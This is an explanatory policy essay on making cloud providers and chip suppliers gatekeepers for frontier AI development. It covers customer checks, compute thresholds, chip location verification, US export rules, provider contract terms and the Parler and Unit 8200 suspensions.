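A cloud provider can usually identify the customers renting enough machines to train a frontier model and can disconnect them within minutes, but it usually doesn't know what they are building or whether it is dangerous. A chip supplier knows even less, because it has little contact with a chip after delivery. Most proposals for making suppliers responsible therefore begin by having them learn more about their customers. The United States now requires some checks on customers, but these are designed to detect ties to China and other arms-embargoed countries, not careless development.

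### What a supplier can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on privacy policies and interviews with cloud providers to examine what they record about their customers.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Number and type of machines, hours rented | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
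| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by running more slowly |
| How hard each chip is working | At some providers | Partly, by running more slowly |
| Code, training data and the model itself | Normally no | Not applicable |

A provider can use billing records to work out the most compute a customer could have used. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. At peak speed they would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and at 40% of peak about 8.3 × 10²⁵. If the law set a threshold of 10²⁶, the provider would know that the customer could have crossed it, but not whether it did. Measurements from the chips would narrow the range.

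A supplier can get some idea of what customers are doing from how they use the chips. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little to the outside world. A model that serves the public exchanges data with its users all day. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training generating answers, as it does when serving users.

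Heim and colleagues cite software that identified, with 95% accuracy, which of ten model designs a job was using, but with a 5% error rate, most of the jobs a provider flags could still be false alarms. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were unreported training runs, software that misclassified 5% of each kind would catch nine or ten of those runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs.

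A chip supplier knows its first buyer, which is often a server maker or a cloud company. It can demand more information when chips are scarce, as Nvidia reportedly does when it asks neoclouds for their customer lists. Nvidia also offers Fleet Intelligence, a service that monitors the condition of a customer's chips. Nvidia's announcement described the service as optional, with software that the customer installs, so a customer with something to hide could leave it off. Nvidia also said its GPUs have no kill switch.

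### Know-your-customer checks

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar duties for companies that provide enough compute to train a frontier model. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations and reviews it regularly.
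2. The provider tracks each customer's usage and begins checks before the customer reaches the threshold.
3. The customer names its directors and anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% of it, and says broadly what the compute is for.
4. The provider checks the answers against government registers and sanctions lists.
5. It watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as training by a customer that said it would only run finished models.
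6. It reports high-risk customers to the government and refuses any that the rules exclude.

One proposed warning sign is a request for far more compute than current leading models needed. Regulators would compare requests with that amount, roughly as they compare a doctor's morphine purchases with a normal order. But an honest developer trying to build the next frontier model would also make such a request.

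The banks' experience suggests that such duties need enforcement. American regulators did little to enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Some customers responded by splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

A developer could split a training run among several clouds in the same way. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to catch this, though antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another. Heim and colleagues suggest also monitoring how fast customers use compute. A developer that trains for a month on one cloud and then moves to another might stay below the threshold for total compute at both, but each provider would see it using compute as fast as a frontier developer does.

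Better algorithms make any fixed threshold less useful. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. Regulators could lower the threshold to keep up, but would then be checking many more ordinary customers.

Small purchases would escape in any case. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes how Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Amazon's cloud to access A100s and H100s that it was barred from buying. Reuters found the purchase in Chinese procurement documents in 2024 and reported that the university spent about $28,000 through an intermediary. At $3 per chip per hour, that would pay for 10,000 chips for less than an hour, which is far too little to train a frontier model.

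### Cloud providers as a regulator's assistants

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers report and cut off customers that break the rules. Suppose developers had to notify the government before any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and a customer rents 50,000 accelerators, saying it is training several small models. The provider compares that claim with the chips' activity. If the two don't match, it asks the customer to explain, and it tells the regulator if the explanation is poor. If the customer instead says it plans one large run, the provider asks for proof of notification before turning on the machines.

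The provider still couldn't tell whether the developer had tested the model for dangerous abilities without looking at the developer's code and data. A technique called confidential computing might make that unnecessary. A sealed environment in the hardware runs the test and signs the result with a cryptographic key, so the developer can prove the result without revealing the model, though the signature doesn't show that the test was a good one. Nvidia's H100 supports sealed environments, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues said nobody had fully validated this use of them in working data centers.

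Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover companies that train models on their own machines. Otherwise Google could avoid checks that Anthropic would face when renting from Google.

### The 2024 draft rule and what came instead

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* explains that each American provider would have needed a written identification program, and that the rule also covered foreign resellers of its services. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have had to report any foreign customer they knew might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

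The proposal relied on two executive orders, one from the end of Trump's first term and one that Biden signed in October 2023 and Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025, lists the rule as not finalized. In spring 2026, *Issues in Science and Technology* still described cloud providers as having no binding duty to verify their customers.

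Export law had a related gap that let Chinese companies legally rent H100s they couldn't buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 Commerce Department opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the department's export rules. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate such rentals, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still going through Congress at the end of July.

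The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule covers these rentals by regulating the chips in the data center. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires exporters and data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers. An overseas data center also needs a license if it starts renting a significant amount of compute to a Chinese-owned company after receiving its chips. Data centers already renting to such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks use.

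Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, the score used in US export controls. That is about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need over five years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers much smaller customers than a scheme for frontier developers would. Data centers that operate together count as one, but a customer might still stay under the threshold by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected companies.

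Know-your-customer checks are compulsory for some overseas compute. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the government had already imposed similar conditions on individual chip exports. But these checks concern nationality and ownership, so a reckless American developer would pass them easily.

### Chips that report their location

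A chip supplier could learn more after delivery if its chips could prove where they were. In the best-developed method, a server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. The chip can be no farther away than:

**signal speed × response time ÷ 2**

Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Singapore messages a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers and can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away. A reply after 30 milliseconds proves little, because the chip could be 3,000 kilometers away or nearby on a slow connection.

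A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) therefore rates the method as harder to fool than GPS or internet addresses. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could still use another machine near the server to answer for the missing chip. The method is also imprecise, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes, though it only has to distinguish one country from another.

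*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says that engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100 and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own. Manufacturers could install it through a software update.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, nevertheless called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't comment, but Nvidia's development work makes his account believable.

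Even if the Chip Security Act becomes law, it may not lead to electronic tracking. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, and periodic inspections would count as one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that a data center operator could hide evidence before a scheduled visit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sensible, and surprise inspections would largely address it.

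Location checks would help a chip supplier notice smuggling, but they wouldn't reveal who was renting a chip in an approved data center or what model the chip was being used to train.

### What the contracts forbid

Cloud providers don't need a new law to refuse a customer, because their acceptable-use terms already let them suspend one. The main limits, as of 2025, were:

| Provider | Forbidden uses | Rules for the provider's own AI services |
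|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Crime, encouraging violence or terrorism, child abuse, hacking, spam | No disinformation, and no weapons that kill without human authorization |
| Microsoft Azure | Crime, hacking, malware, spam, mass surveillance of civilians, unapproved cryptocurrency mining | Customers must test the applications they build and keep people overseeing them |
| Google Cloud | Crime, hacking, malware, spam, unapproved cryptocurrency mining, uses where a failure could kill someone | A separate list of forbidden uses for generative AI |
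| CoreWeave | Illegal or harmful activity, hacking, network abuse, spam | Mostly rents machines, not models |

Any of the four could disconnect a customer whose model was breaking into hospitals' computer systems. But their standard terms don't require a developer that trains its own model on rented machines to test it first. Microsoft's testing requirement applies to businesses building on models that Microsoft supplies. The limits on cryptocurrency mining, which is lawful but often done through stolen accounts or free trials, suggest that providers are willing to restrict lawful computing when it causes them trouble.

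A large developer negotiates its own contract, which could go further. Public accounts of the biggest deals describe prices, delivery dates and exit rights, but none of these deals is known to make supply depend on safety tests. Companies black out parts of the contracts, so they could contain such a condition without disclosing it. A provider could also use an exit clause to end the whole contract over a safety concern. SpaceX, for example, will soon be able to end its contract with Anthropic for any reason by giving 90 days' notice.

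### Parler and Unit 8200

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on AWS. Over several weeks Amazon sent it 98 examples of posts encouraging violence. After rioters stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Amazon decided that Parler couldn't moderate its users adequately and suspended it at the end of January 10.

Parler went offline and sued the next day. It accused Amazon of breaking their contract and of trying to help Twitter, a Parler competitor that had recently signed a deal with AWS. On January 21 Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore the service, finding little evidence for either claim. Parler returned in mid-February with a smaller host, SkySilk. Apple, which had also removed Parler from its app store, readmitted it that spring after Parler agreed to stricter moderation on iPhones.

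In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In May, a Microsoft review had found no evidence that Israel's military was using the company's technology to harm people in Gaza, though Microsoft admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. After the Guardian report, Microsoft opened another review and found support for parts of the report in its own business records, without reading the customer's data.

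On September 25 Microsoft disabled some of Unit 8200's storage and AI services, citing its ban on mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. By then the unit had reportedly moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of Microsoft's data center in the Netherlands and was planning to transfer it to AWS.

In both cases outsiders helped the provider find out what its customer was doing. Anyone could read Parler's posts, and journalists uncovered Unit 8200's activities. A developer's training run produces no public posts, so a cloud provider might need a whistleblower or an outside inspector to learn that something was wrong. Both providers also acted under terms that clearly covered the conduct. A provider worried about an untested model would have a weaker case for suspending the developer unless its contract required testing.

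### Kraakman's four conditions

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman set out when the law should make a third party responsible for preventing someone else's misconduct. The misconduct must be serious, and practical penalties must fail to deter the wrongdoer. The third party must lack enough reason of its own to step in. It must be able and willing to stop the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or who else they could turn to. The law must also be able to make the third party detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

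| Condition | Cloud provider | Chip supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the developer don't deter | Met for catastrophes that no developer could pay for | Same |
| Too little reason to act already | Mostly met, since it earns money from the customer, though bad publicity can change its mind | Mostly met, and it is less exposed to bad publicity over one model |
| Can reliably stop the misconduct | Partly met, since it can disconnect a customer, which may then go elsewhere | Partly met before delivery and hardly at all afterwards |
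| Can detect it at reasonable cost | Met for identity and large training runs, but not for a model's dangers | Met for the first buyer, but not for most later users |

Kraakman distinguished between bouncers, who keep wrongdoers out, and chaperones, who watch over a continuing relationship. A chip supplier can act as a bouncer, but a cloud provider can act as both, so the law can reasonably expect more of the cloud provider.

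Neither chip suppliers nor cloud providers can judge at low cost whether a model is safe. A regulator could avoid this problem by having an expert body assess the developer and issue a certificate, which the cloud provider would check before renting out a large cluster. Pharmacists do something similar when they check a prescription without diagnosing the patient. This check would cost the cloud provider little enough to satisfy Kraakman's fourth condition, but the scheme would depend on the expert body being competent and independent.

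### Privacy and private power

Some critics see customer checks as government surveillance. Issues in Science and Technology argues that providers would share customers' identities, not the contents of their files, much as banks do. Banks report a lot about people's finances, so the comparison isn't entirely reassuring. But a scheme limited to frontier-scale compute would cover a small number of large companies. The 2024 draft, which would have required providers to identify every foreign customer, however small, drew much stronger privacy objections.

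The greater risk for a developer is that the provider learns its business secrets. Google could use records of Anthropic's chip activity to estimate when a competing model would be ready. Providers could reduce this risk by keeping the records away from their own AI teams and sending regulators only the result of each check.

A provider that competes with its customer could also invent a safety concern to hold the customer back. Parler made a similar accusation against Amazon and couldn't support it, but Amazon didn't run a social network like Parler's. A refusal by SpaceX or Google to supply Anthropic, which competes with both, would deserve more suspicion. Published standards, written reasons and a quick appeal to someone independent would make such abuse harder. Parler waited 11 days for its first ruling, and a developer with millions of users could lose many of them in that time.

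Giving the decision to the government would limit the power of private companies, but a government that could order every cloud to disconnect a developer might use that power against a critic. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic makes that easy to imagine. Courts would need to be able to review disconnection orders quickly.

### Where a refused customer can go

Parler was back online after about five weeks. Unit 8200 apparently needed only days to move its data, which is plausible, since 8,000 terabytes would take about a week over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. An AI model is much smaller, and one with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take less than three minutes over the same connection.

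The hard part of switching providers for a frontier developer is finding enough machines. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a rule that covered all of them would leave few places to rent 100,000 accelerators at short notice. A customer that wanted 1,000 would have far more choice, particularly if older servers keep going unsold.

Heim and colleagues think oversight will work only if other countries adopt it too, because developers could otherwise move to places with weaker rules. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds, partly because it would encourage Chinese companies to build their own capacity or rent it elsewhere. A provider that refuses a customer can no longer monitor its usage or cut off its access, and the customer may go to a less careful provider.
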